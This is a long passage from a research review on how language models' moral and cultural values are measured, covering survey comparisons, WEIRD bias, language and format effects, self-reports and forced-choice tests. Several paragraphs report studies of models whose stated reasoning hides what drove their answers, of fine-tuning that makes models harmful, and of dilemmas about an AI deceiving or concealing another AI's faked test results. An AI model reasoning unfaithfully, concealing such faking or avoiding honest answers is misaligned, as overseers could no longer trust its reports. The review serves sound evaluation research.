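Most studies use one of two questionnaires. One is the World Values Survey, whose interviewers question representative samples of adults, usually in their homes. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. On nineteen items, respondents rate how far an action, such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism, can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The other is the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The statements cover six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

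An experimenter gives a model one item at a time, tells it to reply only with a number, repeats this many times and averages the replies. This produces one list of ratings for the model, to set beside a list for each country. The simplest way to compare them is the Euclidean distance:

d = √[(m₁ − c₁)² + (m₂ − c₂)² + … ]

m₁ is the model's rating of the first item and c₁ is the country's average rating of it. Suppose a model rates divorce 9, euthanasia 7 and the death penalty 5. Country A's averages are 5, 3 and 1, so each difference is 4 and the distance is √48, or about 6.9. Country B's averages are 6, 7 and 8, so the differences are 3, 0 and −3 and the distance is √18, or about 4.2. By this measure, the model is closer to Country B.

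But A ranks the three actions in the same order as the model and is just stricter about all of them, while B ranks them in the opposite order. To compare rankings, researchers first subtract each respondent's own average. The model's and A's ratings both become 2, 0 and −2, and B's become −1, 0 and 1. They then calculate the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The model scores 1 with A and −1 with B. Both measures are legitimate, but they measure different things, so which country a model is "closest" to depends on the measure the researchers chose.

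Base models often can't follow an instruction to reply with a number, so a third method uses the probabilities they assign to words. Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, gave small models sentences such as "People in Germany believe abortion is ethically wrong". They compared the probability of the approving and the disapproving ending:

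moral score = average of [log p(approving words) − log p(disapproving words)]

The average covers five pairs of opposites, such as "right" and "wrong". The scores of the three GPT-2 models tested barely correlated with real survey answers. Those models were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful because researchers can apply it to a model before post-training.

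### Closest to the rich West

Psychologists use the acronym *WEIRD* for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Most participants in psychological experiments are WEIRD, although such people are unusually individualistic and trusting of strangers by global standards. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked whether an early GPT model shared the WEIRD outlook. They gave it the World Values Survey, collected 1,000 answers to each question, and compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The comparison used 262 variables covering morality, trust, politics and religion.

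GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 countries with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers tended to be less similar to those of more culturally distant countries (a correlation of −0.70).

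Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is training text from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations, which they summarise as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". The amount of text from each country can't fully explain the pattern, because GPT also resembled Uruguayans, and Uruguay's three and a half million people write very little of the web. GPT probably resembled them because they answer much as Americans and Europeans do. Many of the people who decide how a chatbot should behave work in rich countries, so post-training could explain the correlation just as well. On some aspects of the data, GPT was unlike any human population.

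Durmus and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls. By default, their model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of speakers of the target languages.

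These early studies tested American models, which left open whether models built elsewhere would differ. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave both questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. They compared the models' ratings with those of Chinese and American participants, using cosine similarity after removing each respondent's general tendency to rate high or low. All twenty models answered more like the Americans. On the World Values Survey, similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than to Americans, even though the comparison with Chinese participants used answers the models gave in Chinese. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China.

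The developer's country made surprisingly little difference, given that the Chinese government requires Chinese models to embody socialist values. One possible reason is that Chinese developers also train on large amounts of English web text and on text from other companies' models. This would support Levine and colleagues' remark that today's models are all closely related.

Haslett and colleagues left five models, three of them American, out of the main World Values Survey comparison because they always refused to answer some items, such as whether abortion is justifiable. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, even the average Chinese rating resembled individual Americans slightly more than individual Chinese, so some of the models' apparent American skew must come from how the two groups of people answered. This doesn't explain all of it, because every model's skew was significantly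 larger than that of the average Chinese rating.

The models' moral judgments are closer to those of American liberals than "American" alone suggests. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models from six companies with a nationally representative sample of Americans on how wrong they judged the behaviour in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's answers. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently, which is the pattern of American liberals. For almost every company, the ratings of larger and more capable models were further from the average American's.

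More capable models could move away from average American opinion and still be absorbing the opinions in their training text. Web writers aren't a representative sample of Americans, and a more capable model may just reproduce their opinions more accurately. But Kirgis also found that models from the same company tended to cluster together, as one would expect if post-training matters, though Kirgis acknowledges that the experiment can't identify which stage of training is responsible. *AI Psychometrics* (2024) had found the opposite pattern in older models, which put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. It used the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire instead of scenes, so either the models or the test could explain the reversal.

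### Three abilities that surveys can confuse

A model may know what people in a culture believe, and answer as they would when asked to, yet fail to use their moral concepts when nobody has mentioned the culture's values. Suppose a woman in Jakarta asks a chatbot how to tell her mother that she won't be moving back home. The chatbot might correctly estimate how Indonesians rate loyalty to family, and might give similar ratings when told to answer as an Indonesian, but still write her a page about setting boundaries that never considers what she owes her mother. In this report's terms, family obligation would be an unused concept.

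The wording of a prompt largely determines which of these abilities a study measures:

| What the model receives | What its answer measures |
|---|---|
| A survey item, with no country named | The verdict it gives by default |
| "How would the average person in Indonesia answer?" | Knowledge of what a culture holds |
| "You are from Indonesia", then the item | Answering as a member would |
| The item in Indonesian, with no country named | Whether language alone changes the default verdict |
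| An everyday problem, with no list of answers and no mention of values | Use of the culture's concepts unasked |

The largest test of knowledge is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which the psychologists Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on the six moral concerns, then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

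The models' estimates were too high for Western countries such as Canada and Australia and too low for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They especially overestimated care and authority in the West, and underestimated equality and purity in most countries. Measured by Euclidean distance, the estimates were furthest from people's answers in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The pattern persisted when the researchers surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in the same languages. It also appeared in data from 63 countries that used a different theory of morality. In their conference abstract *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) describe the errors as inaccurate stereotyping.

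Part of the error may come from differences in how people use rating scales. In some countries, people choose the top of a five-point scale more readily, whatever the question. A model that didn't allow for this would underestimate nearly all their ratings while still ranking their concerns correctly, as in the comparison between the imaginary model and country A. The participants answered online, so they may be more educated and more internationally connected than the average person the models had to describe. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but this only partly corrects the problem. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may estimate better.

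A perfect score on this test would not show which morality the model applies when it gives its own verdict. Conversely, a model can estimate Moroccan opinion badly and still reason well about a case once a Moroccan user has explained what matters. *The Culture Within* (2026) separates these possibilities better than a questionnaire can. Its benchmark, CultureLens, contains 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. The prompts can include the country, a relevant value, the true local norm or a norm that contradicts it. A model that does badly with only the country's name but well with the true norm probably lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it. If it follows the false norm just as readily, it is relying on the prompt and can't tell which norm is right. The benchmark collects both choices between two options and free answers, which come closer to testing the third ability. However, a prompt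 that supplies a local norm already indicates that the norm matters.

*Which Humans?* included a small, early test of what a model raises on its own. Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". People in WEIRD societies tend to mention personal qualities, such as being athletic, while people in many other societies more often mention family ties and social roles. GPT mostly listed personal qualities. The prompt allowed answers like "I am a daughter", and the word "daughter" is common in English text, so GPT had the concept available but used it less often than much of the world's population would.

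### The same question in another language

If a model learns moral views along with the language people expressed them in, it might express different views when asked the same question in Chinese and in English. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) reported such an effect in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. They tested GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, with standard measures from cultural psychology, running each measure 100 times in each language. When asked in Chinese, both models gave more weight to a person's ties with others. They were also more likely than in English to attribute people's behaviour to their situation rather than their character, which bears on how much blame someone deserves.

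The effect extended to advice. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which models chose advertising slogans for products such as insurance. In Chinese, they more often recommended slogans about protecting the family, and in English, slogans about the buyer's own peace of mind. Adding "You are an average person born and living in China" to the English prompts produced answers much like the Chinese ones. The models could therefore use either outlook in English, and the language mainly affected which one they used by default.

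In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) found almost no overall effect of language in eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. Each of their main experiments used 30 to 60 items, while Lu and colleagues had often used about a dozen or fewer. Language affected a few models in particular tasks, but none consistently.

Sun and Wang did not replicate the earlier study exactly. They wrote new items because Lu and colleagues hadn't released theirs, and they required the models to give reasons for their answers. In the task about explaining behaviour, they also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so they would have predicted a small difference between languages in that task. The other tasks are better evidence against a general effect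 of language. Language may have mattered less because the models were newer, because they had to give reasons, or because the original effect depended on a few items. Repeating the original items on old and new models, with and without reasons, would show which explanation is right.

A model's answers can vary with language without varying the way human opinion does. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's moral judgements in many languages with two large surveys of human values. The model's answers differed meaningfully between languages, but the differences didn't preserve the moral diversity between countries, and the answers still agreed most with those from WEIRD countries.

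*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested judgements about specific cases instead of survey ratings, giving 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In UniMoral, one of its four datasets, people had judged the dilemmas in their own language, so neither translation nor the use of English speakers' answers for every language could favour English. The models still agreed most with English speakers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a Chinese dataset translated into the other languages, the models scored highest in Russian (0.51) and slightly lower in English, Chinese and Spanish.

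The models may do worse on the Indian dilemmas because they are worse at Hindi, rather than because they apply Western morality. If the two possible answers were about equally common, guessing would score around 0.5, so 0.32 suggests that some models had trouble with the task itself. Researchers could check this with non-moral questions in Hindi that are equally long and complicated. If the models answered those as well as the English ones, the low moral scores would be better evidence of a difference in values.

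Farid and colleagues also analysed the reasons that their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its answers. Another model classified the reasoning, and in five languages it labelled the largest share as utilitarian, meaning based on the consequences of actions. In Hindi, duties were more prominent. The researchers conclude that the models use largely the same moral reasoning in every language even when their verdicts differ. The stated reasons are evidence of how the model justifies a verdict, which may not be how it reached one.

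Farid and colleagues then used OLMoTrace to search OLMo 2's training data for passages that matched its answers. Only about 3 per cent of the words in its English answers belonged to matching passages. When the source was a web page, it was usually in the same language as the answer (about 97 per cent for English, 89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish). They infer that similar moral reasoning can emerge from quite different training text.

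A search for exact wording can't show which language a model learned a moral judgement from, since an answer in Chinese will mostly match Chinese pages even if the model learned the judgement from English ones. The low overlap rules out recitation of long passages, but not this kind of transfer between languages. Influence functions would suit this question better.

### Adapting a dilemma instead of translating it

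A translated dilemma can keep its original cultural setting. A story about a family quarrel at Thanksgiving is still about an American holiday when translated into Korean, and a model might reasonably apply American expectations to it. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, built a benchmark called MCLASH to avoid this. They started from 345 long English dilemmas and had a language model adapt them for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish speakers. A dilemma about Amazon, for example, could become one about the Korean technology company Naver. Native speakers then corrected the results, and the researchers discarded some situations that made no sense in the new setting. The benchmark has 1,852 situations across the six languages, out of a possible 2,070.

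Each situation comes with descriptions of five characters, and the model must judge whether an action is acceptable from a given character's perspective. In one English case, a fire chief in Oregon let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had cut down, and a state ethics commission reprimanded him. The character whose perspective the model must take cares deeply about ethics in public service but also thinks people should forgive honest mistakes, so the right answer to whether punishing the chief is acceptable is "ambiguous". A small model, Qwen3-4B, used only the first value and answered yes.

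Even with the adapted stories, the three small models that Lee and colleagues tested did better in English, Chinese and Spanish than in Korean, Hindi and Malay. Qwen3-4B, for instance, averaged 64 out of 100 in the first group and 53 in the second.

MCLASH measures whether a model can apply values that someone has just described to it, in a setting that fits the language. Because the description supplies the values, a model can score well without knowing what most Koreans think, and the benchmark doesn't measure the model's own verdict. It also treats language as a proxy for culture, so one Spanish version covers both Spain and Peru. Every dilemma was adapted from an English one, so the adaptation could remove situations that don't occur in Korea but couldn't add any that occur only there.

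### When the format changes the answer

All these comparisons assume that a model would give much the same answer if the question were presented slightly differently. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They kept each question's meaning the same but reversed the order of the answer options, or had the model reply with an option's text instead of its number.

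They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the resulting shifts with the differences between human populations. The average answers of the 15 countries in their data had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of the step between adjacent options on a four-point scale. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A study that used only one format could therefore have found that the model's answers were closest to a different country's if it had listed the options in reverse order.

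Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also showed that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgement. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in different countries, it chose "no preference" every time that option was available, but ranked the countries when it was not. The World Values Survey's scale from 1 to 10 similarly forces a neutral model to lean one way or the other, because it has no middle number.

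Khan and colleagues also tried to make the models answer as people from particular countries. With one published prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as countries were from each other. With a prompt the researchers optimised automatically, the ratio was 1.94. They conclude that people from any other country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to answer as someone from that country.

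The comparison is harder on models than it looks if the human figures are national averages, as the between-country figure suggests. National averages are close together because individual disagreements cancel out, while a model has to pick one option at a time. Suppose half of Brazilians strongly agree with a statement and half strongly disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average is 0.5, and every Brazilian is 0.5 away from it. A model that answered exactly like one of them would still appear to match Brazil poorly. A fairer test would measure how far individual Brazilians are from their country's average, or compare the spread of answers from many runs of the model with the spread of human answers.

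The strongest reply to Khan and colleagues is that random variation shouldn't keep producing the same result. Haslett and colleagues found the American skew in all twenty models and on both questionnaires, and Zewail and colleagues found similar errors with two theories of morality. But a shared bias towards certain numbers or answer positions could push many models the same way, so repeating a result with one format doesn't rule out an effect of that format. Haslett and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating, which removes a general preference for high or low numbers but not every bias of this kind.

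A second reply is that the questionnaire may hide an ability. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou also found that reordering the options made models' answers inconsistent, but they report that the answers matched human cultures better when the models weren't forced to choose. This suggests some of the instability comes from making a model choose a number. Khan and colleagues don't think surveys of models are invalid in principle. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, as psychologists often do, and deliberately try to overturn their own results.

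A convincing study would need several further checks:

- It would put every item in several wordings, with the options in both orders, and report only differences between countries that are larger than the differences between formats.
- It would offer a neutral answer and report how often each model chose it or refused, because leaving out refusals can change which models remain in the comparison.
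- It would include non-moral questions in each language, to separate different values from weaker language skills.
- It would test the base model as well as the assistant, for example with sentence probabilities.

Suppose the distance between a model's answers and a country's is 0.30 for the United States and 0.36 for Japan with the options in one order, but 0.37 and 0.33 in the other. Researchers should then report that they can't tell which country is closer. If the United States is closer in nineteen formats out of twenty, the finding doesn't depend on the questionnaire's design.

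### Concepts that no item mentions

Even a perfectly stable questionnaire can measure only the concepts built into it. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire had a single score for fairness, so two people could both score high even if one thought fairness meant equal shares and the other thought it meant reward for effort. The second version scores equality and proportionality separately, so it can detect this disagreement. If people in some culture draw a further distinction that neither version contains, a model could fail to grasp it and still match their answers to either version perfectly.

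The form of the questions also favours some moral traditions over others. The World Values Survey's items on justifiability present morality as a series of verdicts on actions. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane objects to a similar assumption about religion, that each faith contains a rule book whose principles can be extracted. Keane thinks this view suits Judaism, Christianity and Islam best and distorts traditions that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. An average of survey answers would leave out whatever the questions didn't ask about, even if it included every country.

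A survey item can also supply the concept that a researcher hopes to find. A model that rates "children should be taught to be loyal to their country" has been given the idea of loyalty, so its rating can't show whether it would have thought of loyalty by itself. A survey of American workers in 1965 would have had the opposite problem, because its writers had no concept of sexual harassment to ask about. The workers' answers about pay, hours and rude supervisors might have matched a model's on every item without showing whether the workers or the model could recognise sexual harassment.

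## Choices compared with what a model says about itself

A model's answers about which values matter most to it are often a poor guide to what it does, although they are quick to collect and usually well written. Many researchers therefore infer a model's values from its choices.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

A language model produces statements about itself like any other text, by predicting tokens. "I put honesty above loyalty" is a plausible reply to a question about an assistant's values, whether or not the model's choices fit it. People also misjudge themselves, but they can remember some of what they have done, while a model normally has no record of how it answered other users.

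Post-training also teaches models how to describe themselves. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's traits, and Anthropic has trained Claude on documents about its constitution. If a model trained like this calls itself honest, it may be repeating the documents. The training may also have made it more honest, but its description of itself doesn't show that.

Self-reports are least useful for finding a missing concept, because a model can't list a concept it lacks. A model trained on text from before 1970 might list low pay, bullying and dangerous machinery as the wrongs typists suffer at work. The list would omit sexual harassment, and nothing in it would reveal the gap. Asking about sexual harassment by name, as a survey item does, would supply the concept.

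The reasons a model gives for an answer are also self-reports, and they can leave out what changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A), and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. In their step-by-step explanations, the models justified the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

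Newer reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this is not a complete record either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into prompts and looked at cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Similarly, a model's moral verdict could depend on which option came first, even if its explanation discussed only duties and consequences.

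### When models describe themselves correctly

Some self-reports contain real information. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, so it seems to have had information about its own behaviour that wasn't in the records. It had this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

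In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a habit, such as taking risky gambles or writing insecure code, without naming it. The models could then describe the habit when asked.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions change when training makes them harmful and change back when retraining reverses this. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Either dataset can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' responses were and had the models rate themselves, for example as good or evil.

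Across 15 versions, the models' self-ratings were a good guide to which versions were more harmful. The rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

The self-ratings overstated how far the models had recovered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia scored 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves 0.62. After retraining, their harmfulness was still 0.43, but their self-rating had dropped to 0.14. Vaugrante and colleagues also point out that a model might learn to call itself harmful as one more trained response, without introspection.

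In both fine-tuning studies, training had recently given the models a strong tendency that they had words for. Researchers can reasonably use self-reports to look for such tendencies and then check the models' behaviour. The studies don't suggest that a model could report a moral distinction it had never learned to make.

### Building a test from choices

A *behavioural probe* infers values from what a model chooses, writes or does. Suppose researchers want to know how a model weighs honesty against loyalty. They could proceed as follows:

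1. Write many scenarios in which the two values conflict, without naming either. For example, a mechanic knows that his brother, who owns the garage, has charged a customer for a new part and fitted an old one. The customer asks the mechanic whether the part is new.
2. Offer two actions, one honest and one loyal, and require a choice. Human readers should confirm that each action expresses the intended value.
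3. Put each scenario to the model several times in fresh conversations, because its answers are partly random.
4. Repeat the scenarios with different wording and with the options in the opposite order, since the format can change a model's answers just as it does with survey questions.
5. Fit a ranking of the values to all the choices.

A base model may not follow the instruction to choose, but researchers can use unfinished sentences instead, as Yakura and colleagues did with talkie.

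The statistical method for the middle steps comes from Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They put every scenario in six forms, combining three styles of question with two orders of the options. They drew five or ten answers to each form and calculated

P(action) = average over the six forms of (answers choosing the action / valid answers)

An average can hide very different behaviour. If a model chooses the honest act ten times out of ten when it comes first and never when it comes second, its average is 50 per cent. A model that chooses it five times out of ten in either position has the same average. The first model is following the order of the options, and only the second is evenly split between the two acts.

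Scherrer and colleagues therefore measured a model's uncertainty within each form separately from its consistency between forms. For uncertainty they used entropy:

H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of answers choosing one of the two actions. H is 1 for an even split, about 0.7 for a split of 80 to 20, and 0 if the model always chooses the same action. In the example, the model that follows the order has an entropy of 0 in each form and very low consistency, while the model that splits its answers evenly has an entropy of 1 and perfect consistency.

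The test covered 28 models and used 687 scenarios with a clearly better action and 680 without one. Most models chose the better action in the clear cases, but in some scenarios about sport and games, at least seven models strongly preferred to cheat, for example by faking a foul in basketball or taking a shortcut in a marathon. The smallest models were often unsure overall, for different reasons. OpenAI's gave a firm answer to each form of a question, but the answer changed between forms. Google's and BigScience's were uncertain in every form.

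In the ambiguous cases most models had no clear preference, but GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 usually did, and they agreed with each other. The correlation between any two of them was at least 0.75. Their correlation with any model in a second group, mostly open models fine-tuned only on academic datasets, was at most 0.28. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that the four models' shared preferences came from training on human preferences. If so, these verdicts came from post-training rather than the corpus. They couldn't test this because their study included no base models.

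### From choices to a ranking

Once a test covers more than two values, researchers need a way to combine the results of many pairings. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each value a score s:

P(i chosen over j) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)]

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. If honesty scores 1, loyalty 0.5 and obedience 0, the formula predicts that honesty beats loyalty in 62 per cent of their conflicts and obedience in 73 per cent.

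Researchers often multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to convert them to Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings. A gap of 600 Elo points means the higher-scoring option wins 97 per cent of the time. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also included a term for the advantage an option gets from its position in the list, because several of the models they tested strongly favoured one position.

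The formula assumes that a value has the same strength in every situation. A model might put honesty first with customers but loyalty first when the police ask about a brother, and a single score for honesty would average over the two. The scores also can't represent a cycle in which honesty beats loyalty, loyalty beats fairness and fairness beats honesty. Researchers can check for both problems by testing how well the scores predict choices left out of the fit.

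Here is an invented example with only two values. A model says that it ranks honesty above loyalty, and researchers give it 200 different scenarios in which they conflict. It picks the honest act in 90, or 45 per cent. The margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, so the model's true rate is probably between 38 and 52 per cent. In Elo points, honesty is about 35 below loyalty. The researchers can't conclude that the model prefers loyalty, because the range includes 50 per cent. They would need nearly 400 scenarios with the same result for that. But they can say that its choices don't show the priority it claimed, at least in scenarios like these.

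The calculation treats each scenario as independent evidence. If the researchers had instead used 20 scenarios and asked each ten times, the answers within a scenario would tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 200 answers would provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to 16 points. Testing whether a model has a general priority therefore requires more scenarios, because repeating one only shows how consistently the model answers it.

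### Do stated values predict choices?

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with what they say about themselves for 16 values, taken from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. Its test, LitmusValues, has 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI could do something risky, such as deceiving people or seeking power. In one, the model discovers that another AI has been faking some of its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and these wins are used to calculate an Elo ranking of the values.

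They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions about which of two values mattered more. The rank correlation between stated and chosen priorities was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models placed privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. With only 16 values, correlations this size could easily occur by chance, so the stated rankings didn't predict the choices but weren't clearly the reverse of them. Claude's choices were more consistent across settings, such as healthcare and education, than its statements were across wordings of the question (0.76 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). For GPT-4o the difference was smaller, 0.69 against 0.63.

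Part of the mismatch may come from the test. An action usually expresses several values at once, so a value can score well because it appears alongside others that the model favors. "Privacy" may also mean something different in an abstract question than in a dilemma about reading somebody's medical file.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the size of the mismatch depends heavily on whether a model has to choose a side. They reran the comparison on 24 models, allowing the replies "equal preference" and "depends" in some conditions. On the direct questions, models gave one of these replies at least 48 per cent of the time, and in some cases always. When the researchers excluded those replies, stated rankings predicted choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also abstain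 in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so few decisive choices remained.

A model's stated priorities can therefore be informative when it offers them freely, but misleading when a question forces it to rank values it has no firm view about. Reminding a model of its priorities also doesn't reliably make it follow them. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas, its choices often matched that ranking less closely.

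People's choices don't follow their stated values closely either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with decisions in everyday dilemmas, and found an average correlation of 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for people. Other studies find that the gap between what models say about themselves and what they choose varies with the subject. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) reports substantial mismatches across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models that rated themselves higher on certain traits sometimes showed less of those traits when responding to described situations.

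Even the choices in these studies are hypothetical, since they have no consequences. Wang and colleagues argue that such answers aren't truly revealed preferences, and they made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model picked one of two questions and then answered it. All 20 avoided requests for ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear, by 310 Elo points on average. With a gap that size, a model would choose the more comfortable of two otherwise similar questions about 86 per cent of the time. A model could sincerely rank honesty first, answer every question truthfully and still show this tendency, so asking about its values would be unlikely to reveal the tendency.

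### What forced choices can show about a limit

Forced choices are most useful for studying inherited verdicts, but they don't show where those verdicts came from. In LitmusValues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it 10th and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 11th. In one dilemma, an AI grading the technical side of creative writing finds a veiled cry for help about a student's home life. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to report it, and the other two did not. All four models probably learned from much the same web text, so differences in post-training are a likely cause.

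The method shows little about the other kinds of limit. It can't show whether a model would think of only a narrow set of options, because the researchers supply the two actions. The 16 categories also fix the concepts in advance, as a questionnaire does. If a model chose to protect the student because of what a teacher owes a pupil, the test would count this as care or protection. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may lean towards Western ideas of value, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values, may have added its own cultural bias.

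### Values in real conversations

Researchers can avoid fixed categories by studying what models write to ordinary users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply involved judgement, not just facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values each reply expressed, including implied ones. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't match its description and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the reply implies that personal agency matters.

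This produced 3,307 differently named values. A few related to good service were very common, including helpfulness (in 23.4 per cent of conversations) and professionalism (22.9 per cent). Three-quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04 per cent of cases. One of these was filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents.

Data like these come closest to showing which moral concepts a model uses unprompted, because Claude had no list to choose from and the users had real problems. The data also show where a concept comes up. For instance, "healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately often in relationship advice.

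But filial piety may be rare because few users had problems that involved it, not because Claude neglects it. To find out, researchers would need to find the conversations in which a parent's claims mattered, perhaps with help from readers in several cultures, and count how many of Claude's replies considered those claims.

They would also need to separate values that Claude introduced from those it picked up from the user. In supportive replies to users who had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value about 20 per cent of the time. If a user writes that she wants to be a good daughter, a reply about duty to parents shows that Claude can use the concept, but not that Claude would have raised it unprompted.

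### Details that shouldn't matter

A model's choice may depend on morally irrelevant parts of the prompt. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before moral scenarios, including those of Scherrer and colleagues. The stories described something pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). In ambiguous scenarios, a story shifted the probability that a model chose an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

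The tone of the story explains only part of this. In scenarios with a clearly better action, an unpleasant story lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing that action by 30 points compared with no story. The largest drop for any model compared with a neutral story was 9 points, so most of Llama's change came from having any extra text in the prompt. Tone mattered much more when the models judged other people's behaviour. Gemma 3 4B's probability of calling an everyday act wrong was 53 points higher after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one.

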